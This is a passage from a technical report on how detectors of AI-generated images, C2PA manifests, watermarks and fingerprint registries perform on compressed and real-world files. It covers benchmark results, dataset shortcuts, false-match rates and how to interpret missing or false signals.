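RRDataset starts with clean files and damages them in a controlled way. ITW-SM, from *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), contains 10,000 images that had already been posted on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. Half are real pictures from verified accounts, and half come from accounts that openly share AI images.

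The team reports AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI image higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The team retrained several detectors on laboratory images only. SPAI then reached 94 per cent on Synthbuster, a laboratory collection, but 79 per cent on ITW-SM. RINE's score fell from 95 to 84 per cent, and NPR was close to guessing on both collections.

News organisations and AI artists post different things, so a detector could do well on ITW-SM partly by recognising typical AI art. WildAIGC-Bench, released in October 2026, avoids much of this problem by following news events and false claims. Yu and colleagues gathered 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, most of them on subjects such as public affairs and conflict, daily life and sport, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence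 for every label, such as a creator's admission or a published investigation.

Here is the balanced accuracy that the team measured for six of its ten specialised image detectors on all three collections:

| Detector | RRDataset | ITW-SM | WildAIGC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 90.7% | 91.3% | 60.6% |
| OmniAID | 84.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| B-Free | 71.9% | 89.7% | 66.6% |
| DDA | 71.2% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
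| DRCT | 60.4% | 73.0% | 57.8% |
| AIDE | 57.4% | 62.3% | 54.5% |

On average, the ten detectors found 28 per cent of the AI images and falsely flagged 12 per cent of the photographs. Compression can't explain all of these errors. The collection includes photographs in which AI changed only a small area, and its AI images are unusually realistic because people had passed them off as evidence.

General-purpose models did better, finding 52 per cent of the AI images with 6 per cent false alarms, but partly by using clues other than traces in the pixels. Many files were screenshots of posts. When the researchers cropped 126 of them to the picture itself, the general models' detection rate fell by 13 percentage points, while the specialised detectors' rate rose by 5. GPT-5.6 classified a picture of a train as AI-generated because it had a Sora logo, then classified the same picture as plausible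 news footage once the crop had removed the logo. A general model may also have learned that a famous image is fake. Both kinds of clue are useful to someone checking a post.

### When a detector learns the file format

For TextRich, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to make 6,109 posters, receipts, charts, tables and screenshots, and mixed them with 5,986 real ones. The detector NPR detected 81 per cent of the AI images, while the other four detectors found between 8 and 17 per cent. After JPEG compression at quality 65, NPR's detection rate fell almost to zero in all six categories.

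NPR probably relied on something other than the upsampling trace here, so JPEG's removal of that trace is unlikely to explain the result. When the team applied a Gaussian blur with a width of three pixels, which removes an alternation between neighbouring pixels far more thoroughly than JPEG does, NPR's accuracy hardly changed. The generated files were lossless PNGs, while some of the real ones were JPEGs, so NPR may have responded partly to the absence of JPEG damage. Repeating the test with both groups saved in the same format would show how much of the 81 per cent was due to the format.

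If every real image in a training set is a JPEG and every generated one is a PNG, a network can score almost perfectly by learning to recognise JPEG compression. It will do just as well on test images from the same collection, so the researchers will believe it has learned to recognise AI images. On a social network, where almost every image is compressed, the same detector will label almost every image real.

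Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, showed that this had happened. GenImage, a widely used training collection, had JPEG photographs and PNG fakes, and so did several others. The team took a detector trained on GenImage and found that compression made it accept AI images as real. That alone proves little, since compression might have destroyed genuine traces. So they gave the same detector real photographs of faces that had never been through JPEG:

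| Format of the real photographs | Share judged real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

A real photograph contains no traces of generation for JPEG to destroy, so the detector must have used the compression itself as a sign of authenticity. Image size also gave generated images away, because each generator in GenImage produced images of only one size. Removing both differences from the training data made two standard networks more than 11 percentage points better at recognising images from generators not used in training.

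The same mismatch can hide damage as well as exaggerate it. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one reconstruction score seemed to perform better on GenImage after heavy JPEG compression, though compression should not generally help detection. Saving all the files at the same quality beforehand halved the improvement, and almost all of the rest came from one old generator's small images.

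Researchers now know about the problem, and many correct for it. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which introduced the detector B-Free, compressed GenImage's fakes to about the same quality as its photographs before testing. *Déjà VAE* re-saved every test image as a JPEG at quality 95, but still found a shortcut in Chameleon, a newer collection meant to represent the open web. All 14,863 real images in Chameleon are exactly 500 pixels wide, and only one of the 11,170 generated ones is. A rule that flagged every image of any other width would catch 99.99 per cent of the fakes with no false alarms. The detectors in the study resize or crop every picture first and gained little from this, but a system that reads the image's dimensions could score almost perfectly on Chameleon and be useless elsewhere.

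Even a deliberate correction for image size can change which detector does better. To match the size of the AI images in Synthbuster, the study either shrank large camera photographs or cropped them. Its detector found 4.4 percentage points more AI images than SimLBR when the photographs were shrunk and 9.7 points fewer when they were cropped, although the AI images were the same both times. A ranking of detectors from a single collection is therefore weak evidence about which one to use.

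### Real photographs flagged as AI

Compression makes some detectors more likely to label an image real, but it can make others more likely to label it generated. The reconstruction detectors in *Déjà VAE* had a threshold that allowed 5 per cent false positives on unprocessed photographs, but they flagged 15 to 19 per cent after the photographs were saved as JPEGs at quality 75. Blur can cause even more false positives, because a blurred picture is easy to reconstruct whatever its origin. AEROBLADE, an older reconstruction detector, flagged 48 per cent of slightly blurred photographs.

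WebP, an image format common on websites, has a similar effect. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tested two versions of a detector that uses cues derived from language. WebP compression raised the scores of real images by 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations and hardly changed those of AI images. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold started at 5 per cent false positives, these shifts would raise the rate to about 23 and 29 per cent. A correction learned from real images removed most of the shift, but it also lowered the scores of WebP AI images by about one standard deviation, which makes them easier to miss.

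*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that a system combining five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, with 66 of the errors being false alarms. The misjudged files had a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the others. This is consistent with heavy compression causing errors, but plain pictures also produce small files, so the content may have played a part.

AI-based compression is a more serious threat. JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, uses a neural network to turn a picture into a compact description and another to expand it again. The expansion resembles the last step of an image generator and leaves similar peaks in the spectrum. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, compressed the test images of nine detectors with it. Averaged over the nine, the false-positive rates were:

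| Compression | Size of a one-megapixel picture | Real images flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | – | 11% |
| JPEG AI, 1.0 bit per pixel | 125 kB | 28% |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 bits per pixel | 63 kB | 39% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | 15 kB | 72% |

Individual detectors differed widely from these averages. At the strongest compression, the share of real images flagged rose from 3 to 96 per cent for one detector, but from 1 to only 16 per cent for another. A third flagged at least 97 per cent of real images at every setting in the table. If a popular app switched to JPEG AI, some detectors could start flagging most of its users' photographs, even though only the compression had changed.

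Some phone cameras use AI to create part of the picture, so a detector that flags a genuine photograph may have correctly found traces of generation in it. In March 2023 a Reddit user presented evidence that Samsung phones added texture to photographs of the moon, and Samsung confirmed within days that it used deep learning to improve them, as *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) recounts. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a QR code that a low-light enhancement made unreadable.

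It is still unclear how often phone processing causes false alarms. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, reports that most detectors became much less accurate on RAW images from an iPhone, but not on small, compressed photographs from the web. It attributes the drop to the phone's processing. However, RAW files also lack the compression that many detectors have learned to associate with real photographs, which could account for some of the drop.

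In a larger test, reported in *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors on up to 9,115 phone photographs from the web. The detectors flagged between 17 and 91 per cent of the photographs as AI-generated, but the thresholds explain much of this. The researchers set each threshold so that false positives and misses were equally common on a collection of recent AI and real images. The best detector had an AUC of only 62 per cent on that collection. If its scores follow bell curves, its two error rates meet at about 41 per cent, which is too high for a public service. When the researchers allowed 5 per cent false positives on the same collection, no detector found more than 13.5 per cent of the AI images, which is a fairer summary of their performance.

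The photographs were also too old to settle the question about AI enhancement. The team drew its sample from 935,399 photographs, only 212 of which came from phones released in 2021 or later.

### Speech and video

Detectors of synthetic speech face the same losses as audio watermarks, since phone lines remove traces in the higher frequencies and compression can remove quiet ones. Neural codecs could also cause false alarms. They regenerate a real person's voice, so a detector that looks for signs of synthesis could flag a genuine speaker. A detector's score on clean studio recordings is therefore no guide to how well it works on phone calls. These conclusions follow from how the channels work, and measuring the error rates would require tests with real calls.

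A video detector can combine evidence from many frames, though compression errors are correlated between them. It can also learn differences in format instead of traces of generation. If the real clips in a training set come from phones and the fakes come straight from a generator, the two groups may differ in codec, frame rate and compression, and the detector can learn any of these.

### What retraining can and can't repair

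A detector trained only on clean files may improve a great deal when its developers add damaged ones to the training data. Konstantinidou and colleagues retrained four types of detector and report an average gain in AUC of 26.87 per cent over the original versions. Adding AI images collected from Twitter, together with more real photographs, raised SPAI from 79 to 98 per cent on ITW-SM. Randomly compressing, blurring and cropping the training images raised another detector, DMID, from 82 to 92 per cent. Such damage gave NPR almost no average gain across three test collections, probably because NPR relies on one fragile trace.

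Some of these gains may come from learning what AI art on Twitter looks like. Other work suggests that better examples of ordinary AI images can improve robustness. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) adjusted a generator until it produced realistic pictures that their detector mistook for real, then retrained the detector on them. The detector's average balanced accuracy over seven collections rose from 87.4 to 93.9 per cent. On GenImage, with the format difference largely removed, balanced accuracy stayed above 90 per cent after JPEG compression at quality 65, halving the size, or strong blur. The team applied these changes one at a time, but a forwarded picture may go through all of them.

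Training a detector to handle one kind of damage can make it worse at handling another. *FAIR* (2026) describes a training method that improved the detector PatchCraft by 18.55 per cent at JPEG quality 95 but made it worse at quality 50. This is probably because the method teaches a detector to rely on shapes and edges, and heavy compression adds false edges where JPEG blocks meet. In *Déjà VAE*, training on resized and compressed images raised detection of enlarged fakes from 73 to 85 per cent, but it didn't help on web images, and false alarms on resized photographs roughly doubled.

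Developers can reduce false alarms by adding damaged real photographs to the training set. When *Déjà VAE* included blurred photographs labelled as real, one detector flagged 4 per cent of degraded GenImage photographs, compared with 40 per cent without them. Cannas and colleagues found early signs that adding JPEG AI images helps in the same way. But developers have to know which kinds of damage to include, and a new codec or camera app can introduce kinds they left out.

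Combining detectors is another partial remedy. Adding the reconstruction score to SimLBR's score raised detection on Chameleon from 84 to 87 per cent and lowered false alarms on degraded photographs from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent. The combined detector can use the fragile trace when it is present and still rely on SimLBR when it is absent.

Detecting small edits remains a largely unsolved problem. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 AI-edited pictures whose original photographs they could find. For 17 of these pairs, most of the systems accepted both versions as real. One of the edited pictures had served as evidence that someone had cleared a fire hazard. The AI had removed two parked vehicles and left the rest of the street unchanged, and none of the systems could tell the two versions apart.

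## Recovering a lost record through watermarks and fingerprints

If the company that made a picture kept a copy of its manifest, a checker can look up that copy even after a platform has deleted the manifest from the file. The checker searches using either an identifier carried by a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its pixels. C2PA calls both soft bindings because they can still match after the file's bytes have changed.

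### From a stripped file to its manifest

The preparation happens before publication. The company embeds a watermark with a unique identifier, or computes a fingerprint, and records the result in the manifest together with the name of the method. It then signs the manifest and puts one copy in the file and another in an online repository. When a platform strips the file, a checker can work back to the stored copy:

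| Step | What the checker needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the watermark or compute the fingerprint | Software for the method the company used | The method is unknown, or the picture is too damaged |
| Find the repository | Its address | The company never published one |
| Search it | Permission, and an entry for this picture | Nobody registered the picture, or another one matches |
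| Download the manifest | A repository that still works | The operator has closed it |
| Validate the manifest | A list of trusted issuers | The certificate has expired |

C2PA has published a standard interface for finding and downloading manifests. The checker's software sends either the identifier or the picture itself, and the repository returns a list of matching manifests, with a default maximum of ten. The repository can also score each match from 0 to 100.

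A recovered manifest's hard binding matches only the original file, so only the watermark or fingerprint connects the manifest to the compressed copy. C2PA classes watermarks and fingerprints as soft bindings and forbids using them as hard bindings.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a working service of this kind. A developer reads the TrustMark identifier from a picture and sends both to Adobe, which compares the watermark and a fingerprint with its repository. Adobe returns the manifest's name and an address for downloading it. The developer needs an access key from Adobe, and the search covers only that repository.

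### Which registry to ask

C2PA has no central registry. News organisations, watermark vendors and AI companies can each run a manifest repository, and C2PA envisages browsers that query the well-known ones automatically. Recovery is simplest inside one company. If a publisher's old editing software strips manifests, the publisher can read the watermark at the end of production and restore the manifest from its own repository, because it already knows the watermarking method and the repository's address.

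An outsider with a picture from a social network knows neither. The official C2PA list of soft-binding methods is meant to help. On 4 November 2026 it had 57 entries, 48 for watermarks and nine for fingerprints. Only nine entries include a lookup address, and one of those belongs to a demonstration service whose signatures no trusted issuer backs. The entries from Adobe and Microsoft don't include one. SynthID isn't on the list at all, so a checker can't use the list to get from the watermark in a ChatGPT image to a manifest.

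The list is also becoming more fragmented. ImmoStory, which makes AI property videos, and AIDR Studio, which makes AI speech, joined it in October, citing the EU's marking duty. Each has its own identifiers for its clips, and only AIDR Studio's entry includes an address.

C2PA proposes a shared directory on a distributed ledger, a database that many organisations maintain jointly. A publisher can enter a watermark's identifier and the address of the repository that holds the manifest. The checker looks up the identifier and contacts that repository. This works well for watermarks with error correction, which return either the exact identifier or an error, but poorly for fingerprints, because a compressed copy's fingerprint often differs from the registered one by a few bits and a directory that looks for exact values would miss it. Publishers don't have to use the directory. Young and colleagues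 treat the choice between a central and a decentralised collection of manifests as an open research question.

### How a fingerprint recognises a copy

Perceptual hashes, such as pHash and Meta's PDQ, are soft hashes. PDQ shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and computes a 256-bit hash from the result. Each bit depends on the whole frame, so a crop can change many bits at once.

A learned copy detector is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train it on pictures and their cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copies until a picture and its copies produce nearly the same list and unrelated pictures produce very different ones. SSCD and the winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge work this way. DINOv2 also produces this kind of list, but its developers trained it for general image recognition. Its list reflects what a picture shows,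 so it copes well with crops but may confuse two photographs of the same object.

Kazempourradi and colleagues compared these methods in the fingerprint track of their October 2026 benchmark. They registered 5,000 product photographs from Amazon listings among 93,985 others, then altered 2,000 of the 5,000 in 35 ways and looked up every altered copy. A search succeeded only if the right picture ranked first and its score passed a threshold set to allow one false match in ten million comparisons.

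| Method | Type | Stored size per picture | Copies found | Licensed for commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 competition winner | Learned copy detector | 1 kB | 75.5% | No |
| SSCD | Learned copy detector | 2 kB | 71.2% | No |
| DINOv2, base model | General image network | 3 kB | 65.0% | Yes |
| DINOv2, small model | General image network | 1.5 kB | 61.2% | Yes |
| PDQ, also trying mirrored and turned versions | Perceptual hash | 32 bytes | 54.6% | Yes |
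| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 32 bytes | 49.5% | Yes |
| ISCC, an ISO standard | Perceptual hash | 8 bytes | 42.7% | Yes |

The two best methods are off limits to a commercial service because their developers trained them on data licensed only for non-commercial research.

The percentages depend on the mix of alterations. Nearly every method worked after compression, shrinking and colour changes, so even PDQ should recognise most pictures after a simple upload. The methods differed mainly on geometric changes. After a crop that kept 70 per cent of each side, SSCD ranked the right picture first 98 per cent of the time and the small DINOv2 model 91 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for ISCC and 0 per cent for PDQ.

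The methods mostly failed on screenshots. When the team pasted pictures into a mock social media page, the best method ranked the right picture first in 18 per cent of cases, the best commercially usable method did so in 4 per cent, and the perceptual hashes never did. A fingerprint of the whole screenshot includes the buttons and captions as well as the picture.

Text can also be fingerprinted. One method on C2PA's list, from the company WritersLogic, computes a 256-bit code from overlapping groups of four characters, ignoring capitals, punctuation and hidden characters. It also stores codes for overlapping stretches of 512 characters, so that an excerpt can match. According to the method's entry on the list, the code withstands light editing but not paraphrasing, though the entry gives no detection rates.

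### Why a larger registry makes more mistakes

A false match attaches someone else's provenance to a picture. As with watermark payloads, each extra registry entry adds to the risk. If N is the number of entries and p the chance of a false match per comparison, then

expected false matches per search = N × p

| Registry size | At 1 in 10 million | At 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 98,985 (the benchmark) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
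| 10 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 10 |

The benchmark's error rates are consistent with the formula. In 26,820 searches for unregistered pictures, PDQ returned a false match 1.0 per cent of the time and the small DINOv2 model 0.7 per cent. With ten million entries, the same threshold would produce an average of one false match per search. Some searches would return several and others none, but that average is far too high for an automatic service.

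Keeping false matches to 1 per cent of searches in a registry of ten million would require a false-match rate of one in a billion comparisons. The benchmark can't show how many copies a method would still find at that rate. Its threshold-setting searches involved about 2.7 billion comparisons, which would yield only about three false matches, and the team required at least five to set a threshold. At one in 100 million, SSCD's detection rate fell slightly, from 71.2 to 69.7 per cent, and the small DINOv2 model's fell from 61.2 to 57.1 per cent. No threshold was strict enough for the 64-bit versions of pHash and ISCC, because different pictures too often had identical codes.

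Near-copies affect the results more than the choice of method does. Online shops reuse designs, for example by printing the same artwork on cases for different phones. Before scoring, the team removed 6,015 near-copies from the registry and 486 from the unregistered pictures. When it left them in and counted them as separate pictures, the threshold had to rise so far that the competition winner found only 21.2 per cent of copies instead of 75.5, and the base DINOv2 model 19.9 per cent instead of 65.0. A registry of AI images would have the same problem whenever users save several slight variations of one picture.

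Comparing details doesn't solve this. For each search, the team checked the best match for small features that lined up with the stored original. With false matches held at the same level, this extra check found no more copies, because two phone cases with the same artwork also match in their details. A registry can avoid the conflict by grouping variants under one entry, but a match then identifies the design, not the exact file the company signed.

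### Combining watermarks and fingerprints

The same team also watermarked the registered images, recordings and videos before altering them, so it could test both kinds of search on the same copies.

| Content and methods | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: TrustMark-Q and small DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 55% | 69% |
| Audio: AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 21% | 71% |
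| Video: Video Seal and ISCC | 92% | 62% | 62% | 92% |

For images, using both methods adds seven percentage points to the watermark's result. The combined result is below the 85 per cent expected if the two failed independently, so they often fail on the same copies. Neither survived large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, or screenshots. The TrustMark watermark did better than the fingerprint with added noise and text overlays, but the fingerprint could still match pictures with added borders or a slight tilt, which defeat the watermark.

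Audio fingerprints identify more copies than the watermark does. Chromaprint compares short stretches of sound, so it recognised five-second excerpts of 30-second tracks every time. The ISCC audio code, which summarises the whole file, recognised 10 per cent of them. Raising the pitch by two semitones reduced Chromaprint's success rate to 1 per cent, and the watermark didn't survive the change either.

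AudioSeal also has too few identifiers for a large registry. Its 16 bits allow 65,536 values, so in a registry of a million recordings, about 15 would share each value. Even among the benchmark's 200 recordings, two received the same value.

For video, the watermark worked in almost every case where the fingerprint did. However, the 92 per cent figure is for confirming an expected payload, which is easier than identifying an unknown clip. The fingerprint results are also rougher than those for images, because the team set the thresholds using only 20 unregistered clips. The thresholds were meant to produce false matches in 1 per cent of searches for unregistered clips but produced them in 3.2 to 6.8 per cent.

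A registry can filter out some of the watermark decoder's mistakes. TrustMark's decoder found a seemingly valid message in 2.7 per cent of searches with unmarked, unregistered images. The watermark's 61 data bits allow more than two quintillion identifiers, so if a company assigns them at random, a false reading will almost never match one in use, and the search will correctly find no manifest.

### Registering the published version

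Adding a watermark changes an image and can therefore change its fingerprint. The benchmark compared the fingerprint of each watermarked image with that of its unmarked original. The ISCC codes differed by more than the match threshold in 62.0 per cent of pairs. The share was 17.7 per cent for SSCD, 5.7 per cent for the small DINOv2 model and 0.3 per cent for PDQ.

ISCC trims uniform borders before it computes the code. Many product photographs have white backgrounds, and a watermark too faint to see can change where the trimming stops, and therefore the code. This effect may be smaller for pictures without plain borders. ISCC recognised 19 per cent of the altered copies when the registry held the codes of the unmarked originals, and 47 per cent when it held the codes of the watermarked versions.

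A company should therefore add the watermark first, compute the fingerprint from the watermarked picture, and only then create the hard binding and sign the manifest.

Registry operators also need to check that their software produces the same fingerprint on different processors. The team computed fingerprints of the same 200 image files on two types of processor. PDQ and ISCC gave identical results on both, but the older Marr–Hildreth hash gave different codes for 89 per cent of the images. For 23 of the 200, the difference was too large for the two codes to count as a match.

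### The case for three signals

In 2024 John Collomosse and Andy Parsons of Adobe proposed combining signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints to establish provenance. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, a summary from a group led by Adobe, explains how each offsets another's weakness. Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to strip. A watermark survives stripping and leads back to the metadata. Someone could copy the watermark onto another picture, but a fingerprint stored in the signed metadata exposes the copying.

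Suppose someone transfers the watermark from a news agency's photograph to a fake. A checker reads the identifier and retrieves the agency's genuine manifest, which contains a fingerprint of the genuine photograph. The fake's fingerprint doesn't match, so the checker rejects the result.

Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, also favour linking signed metadata with a watermark. They consider a result highly reliable if the checker validates a manifest in the file or uses a watermark to recover a valid one. But they conclude that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation" and is costly to scale. They would reserve it for investigators who examine important cases by hand, and recommend that a person review possible matches.

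The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different uses of a fingerprint. Searching a whole registry produces more false matches as the registry grows, which supports Microsoft's caution. In Adobe's proposal, the watermark first selects one manifest and the fingerprint only confirms it. That takes a single comparison, so the risk of a false match doesn't grow with the registry. Requiring confirmation rejects some genuine copies. In the benchmark, the watermark succeeded for 62 per cent of images, but the watermark and the fingerprint both succeeded for only 55 per cent. A service could accept a looser fingerprint match at this stage, since a single comparison is unlikely to produce a match by chance.

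The benchmark also suggests that human review costs much more than computing fingerprints. At cloud prices, fingerprinting a million images costs $1.29 with PDQ and $0.66 with the small DINOv2 model. But at PDQ's 1 per cent error rate, a service that searched for a million unregistered pictures a day would have to review about 10,000 false matches. It would also have to store thumbnails for reviewers to look at, as well as the codes. For video, it may need fingerprints of individual frames and the soundtrack.

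A fingerprint match doesn't show that a picture is unaltered. In tests with SSCD, 99 per cent of pictures still matched after an edit to 1 per cent of their area, and 33 per cent after an edit to a quarter of it. The fingerprint would probably still match after an edit such as removing two parked vehicles from a street. If the repository keeps the original picture, however, the checker can line up the two versions and look for differences. This worked fairly well in the benchmark, though skilful AI retouching was the hardest edit to locate.

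Neither proposal guarantees protection from a determined attacker. Young and colleagues expect advanced adversaries to defeat all three signals. Kazempourradi and colleagues could make unrelated images match a chosen registry entry by changing each pixel slightly. The learned copy detectors, which find the most copies, were the easiest to fool.

### Privacy and coverage

Recovering a manifest can restore information that its owner meant to remove. A photographer might delete the location from a manifest before publication while a repository still holds an earlier version that includes it. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* warns that a soft binding can lead to such a version and recommends informing creators of this risk.

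A fingerprint can reveal part of a picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to rebuild small thumbnails from fingerprints alone. Thumbnails made from the small DINOv2 model's fingerprints showed recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. When used as search queries, these thumbnails retrieved the right original from 5,000 pictures 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance. Anyone who can read a manifest can read the fingerprint in it, so the team recommends keeping raw fingerprints on the server or scrambling them with a secret key. An attacker with the wrong key did no better than chance on scrambled fingerprints, but scrambling also reduced the share of copies found from 61.2 to 51.9 per cent.

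The person checking a picture also gives up some privacy. Adobe's documented search requires uploading the picture, so Adobe receives a copy. Sending only a watermark identifier reveals less, but a browser that looked up every watermark automatically would still give registry operators a record of the marked pictures its user had seen.

Recovery also works only for registered content. If a generator adds a watermark but stores no manifest, the checker can read the identifier but has no manifest to retrieve. Fingerprints have an advantage here because a company can compute them for pictures it has already published, as long as it kept the files. Both methods depend on the repository staying open. If its operator shuts it down, the watermarks remain readable, but their identifiers no longer lead to a manifest.

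## How missing, false and conflicting signals are read

A person who checks a file sees the result but not what happened to the file in transit. The tool may find nothing, report an error, or report a signal that was never there, and two tools may disagree.

### How each technology fails

Each kind of signal tends to fail in its own way:

| Signal | The checker finds nothing if | The checker gets an error if | The checker gets a wrong positive if |
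|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | An app dropped it | It no longer matches the file, or its certificate has expired | The signer recorded something untrue |
| Watermark | Processing weakened it, or the tool reads only other companies' marks | The detection service is unavailable | The decoder mistakes noise for a message |
| Fingerprint | Nobody registered the original, or the copy differs too much | The registry is unavailable | Another picture has a similar code |
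| Artefact detector | Compression removed the traces | Rarely, since it can score almost any file | Compression, blur or phone software left similar traces |

Damage to the file itself regularly causes explicit errors only with signed manifests. With the other signals, it usually causes a silent failure.

When a tool can't reach a registry, the failed lookup provides no information about the file, so Young and colleagues list "no access" and "not detectable" as separate results. If a tool displays "nothing found" for both, a server fault looks like evidence about the file.

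### What to conclude from a missing mark

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made, that the generators marked 180 of those, and that the checker never reports a mark that isn't there. If 90 per cent of the marks survive, the checker finds 162. Of the other 838 images, 138 are AI-made, so an image without a detectable mark has a 16 per cent chance of being AI-made. If only 10 per cent survive, the checker finds 18, and 282 of the other 982 images are AI-made. The chance is then 29 per cent, almost the same as the 30 per cent before checking.

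In general, if a is the share of images that are AI-made, m the share of those with a mark and s the share of marks that survive, then

chance that an image without a detectable mark is AI-made = a(1 − ms) / (1 − ams)

| AI-made | Of those, marked | Marks that survive | Chance of AI if the checker finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 100% | 15% |
| 30% | 60% | 90% | 16% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
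| 30% | 100% | 90% | 4% |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 28% |
| 5% | 60% | 90% | 2% |
| 80% | 60% | 90% | 65% |

Once most marks survive, making them more robust hardly helps. Raising survival from 90 to 100 per cent lowers the chance that an image with no detectable mark is AI-generated only from 16 to 15 per cent, because 120 of the AI images never had a mark. Getting every generator to mark its output, with survival still at 90 per cent, would lower the chance to 4 per cent. But if few marks survive, even universal marking barely lowers it.

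A tool can't attach a fixed meaning to a negative result. In the last two rows, the same result leaves a 2 per cent chance that an image is AI-generated if it comes from a collection with few AI images, and a 65 per cent chance if it comes from a feed full of them.

A checker rarely knows any of these numbers for a given picture. The share of marked images should count only marks that the tool can read, and the chance that a mark survives depends on the route the file took. Pictures that people pass off as real may also be marked less often than average, because anyone who plans to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark.

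### Google's public SynthID Detector

Google's SynthID Detector is a website where people can upload a file and check it for a SynthID watermark. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it opened to users worldwide in October after more than a year of limited testing. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners whose output the detector recognises alongside Google's own, with Apple to follow. The detector accepts pictures, videos and audio, but not text.

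In the September 2026 upload test, the researchers found SynthID in files from three of the ten generators: Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. A SynthID check would have come back negative even for an untouched picture from any of the other seven, which include Grok, Adobe and Meta AI.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) uses the site's list of common questions to explain the detector's two possible answers. "Watermark detected" means an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means the tool found no confident signal, which doesn't rule out AI. Google says an AI file may get this answer because its generator doesn't use SynthID or because heavy changes have weakened the mark. It advises users to upload the best available copy and to look for other evidence before deciding. It also says the tool can,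 very rarely, report a watermark in a file that never had one.

A negative result from the detector can mean at least three things: the file was made without AI, it came from a generator outside the scheme, or its watermark has become too weak to detect. The user can't tell which. Finding a less compressed copy helps only in the third case.

Google bans automated bulk checks on the site and limits daily use, so outsiders would struggle to test enough files to measure its error rates.

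Other tools can give different results for the same file. Google said in a March 2026 help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, that its Gemini app could recognise only content from Google's own AI tools. Under that rule, a ChatGPT picture with an intact SynthID mark would test negative in Gemini, although the public detector now covers OpenAI's marks.

Gemini also doesn't give a plain yes or no. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, it checks for the watermark and uses "its own reasoning" to add context. Users may struggle to separate the watermark result from the model's inferences about the picture.

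OpenAI's checking tool has similar limits, even for the company's own output. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, says OpenAI warns of weak signals in files that have lost their metadata, have a degraded watermark or were made before the company added these signals.

### Marks that were never there

A detected watermark is strong evidence only if the detector rarely reports one by mistake. TrustMark's own detector doesn't meet that condition, since it found messages in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of the unmarked images in the October 2026 benchmark.

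Those percentages count an image if any of four readings went wrong. Kazempourradi and colleagues read each of the 85 images untouched, as a JPEG at quality 75, at half size and after a crop. The error rate for a single reading was lower:

| TrustMark version | Images with a false detection | False detections per reading | Most bits matching an expected payload (74 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 of 85 (5.9%) | 7 of 340 (2.1%) | 69 |
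| Q | 8 of 85 (9.4%) | 9 of 340 (2.6%) | 69 |
| B | 10 of 85 (11.8%) | 13 of 340 (3.8%) | 71 |
| C | 13 of 85 (15.3%) | 15 of 340 (4.4%) | 69 |

A tool that tries several versions of a picture to recover a weak mark therefore also gets more false detections. The type of picture may matter too. High-dynamic-range panoramas had the highest rate of any group, three out of eight, but eight images are too few to establish a pattern.

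Even a 2.6 per cent error rate can make positive results unreliable when few real marks survive. In the example with 1,000 images, 90 per cent survival gives 162 real detections and about 22 false ones. At 10 per cent survival, there are 18 real detections and about 26 false ones, so most detections are false. Losing marks in transmission makes both positive and negative results less informative.

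The last column of the table shows that testing for an expected payload removed these false detections, even when the team compared each reading with dozens of unrelated payloads. A publisher checking its own archive can use this test because it knows which payload each picture should contain, but a reader with a picture from a stranger usually can't.

A reading can also change when the file doesn't. The payload bits read from the two benchmark videos depended on the processor's colour conversion. Both videos had a very strong version of the Video Seal watermark, and the decoder's scores for some bits were close to zero, the threshold between reading a bit as 0 and reading it as 1.

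In a follow-up test on the first 16 frames of every clip, each machine also read frames that the other had converted. This changed the scores by up to 0.92 and altered bits in 8 of 24 cases. Changes were probably more common in this test because the decoder had fewer frames to average.

One changed bit rarely affects the result of an expected-payload test, which requires at least 167 of Video Seal's 256 bits to match. But a clip with exactly 167 matches on one computer could have 166 on another, and so be detected on the first but not the second. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend specifying the colour conversion exactly, or designing the detector to work on the video's original colour data.

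### A valid manifest and an AI watermark in one file

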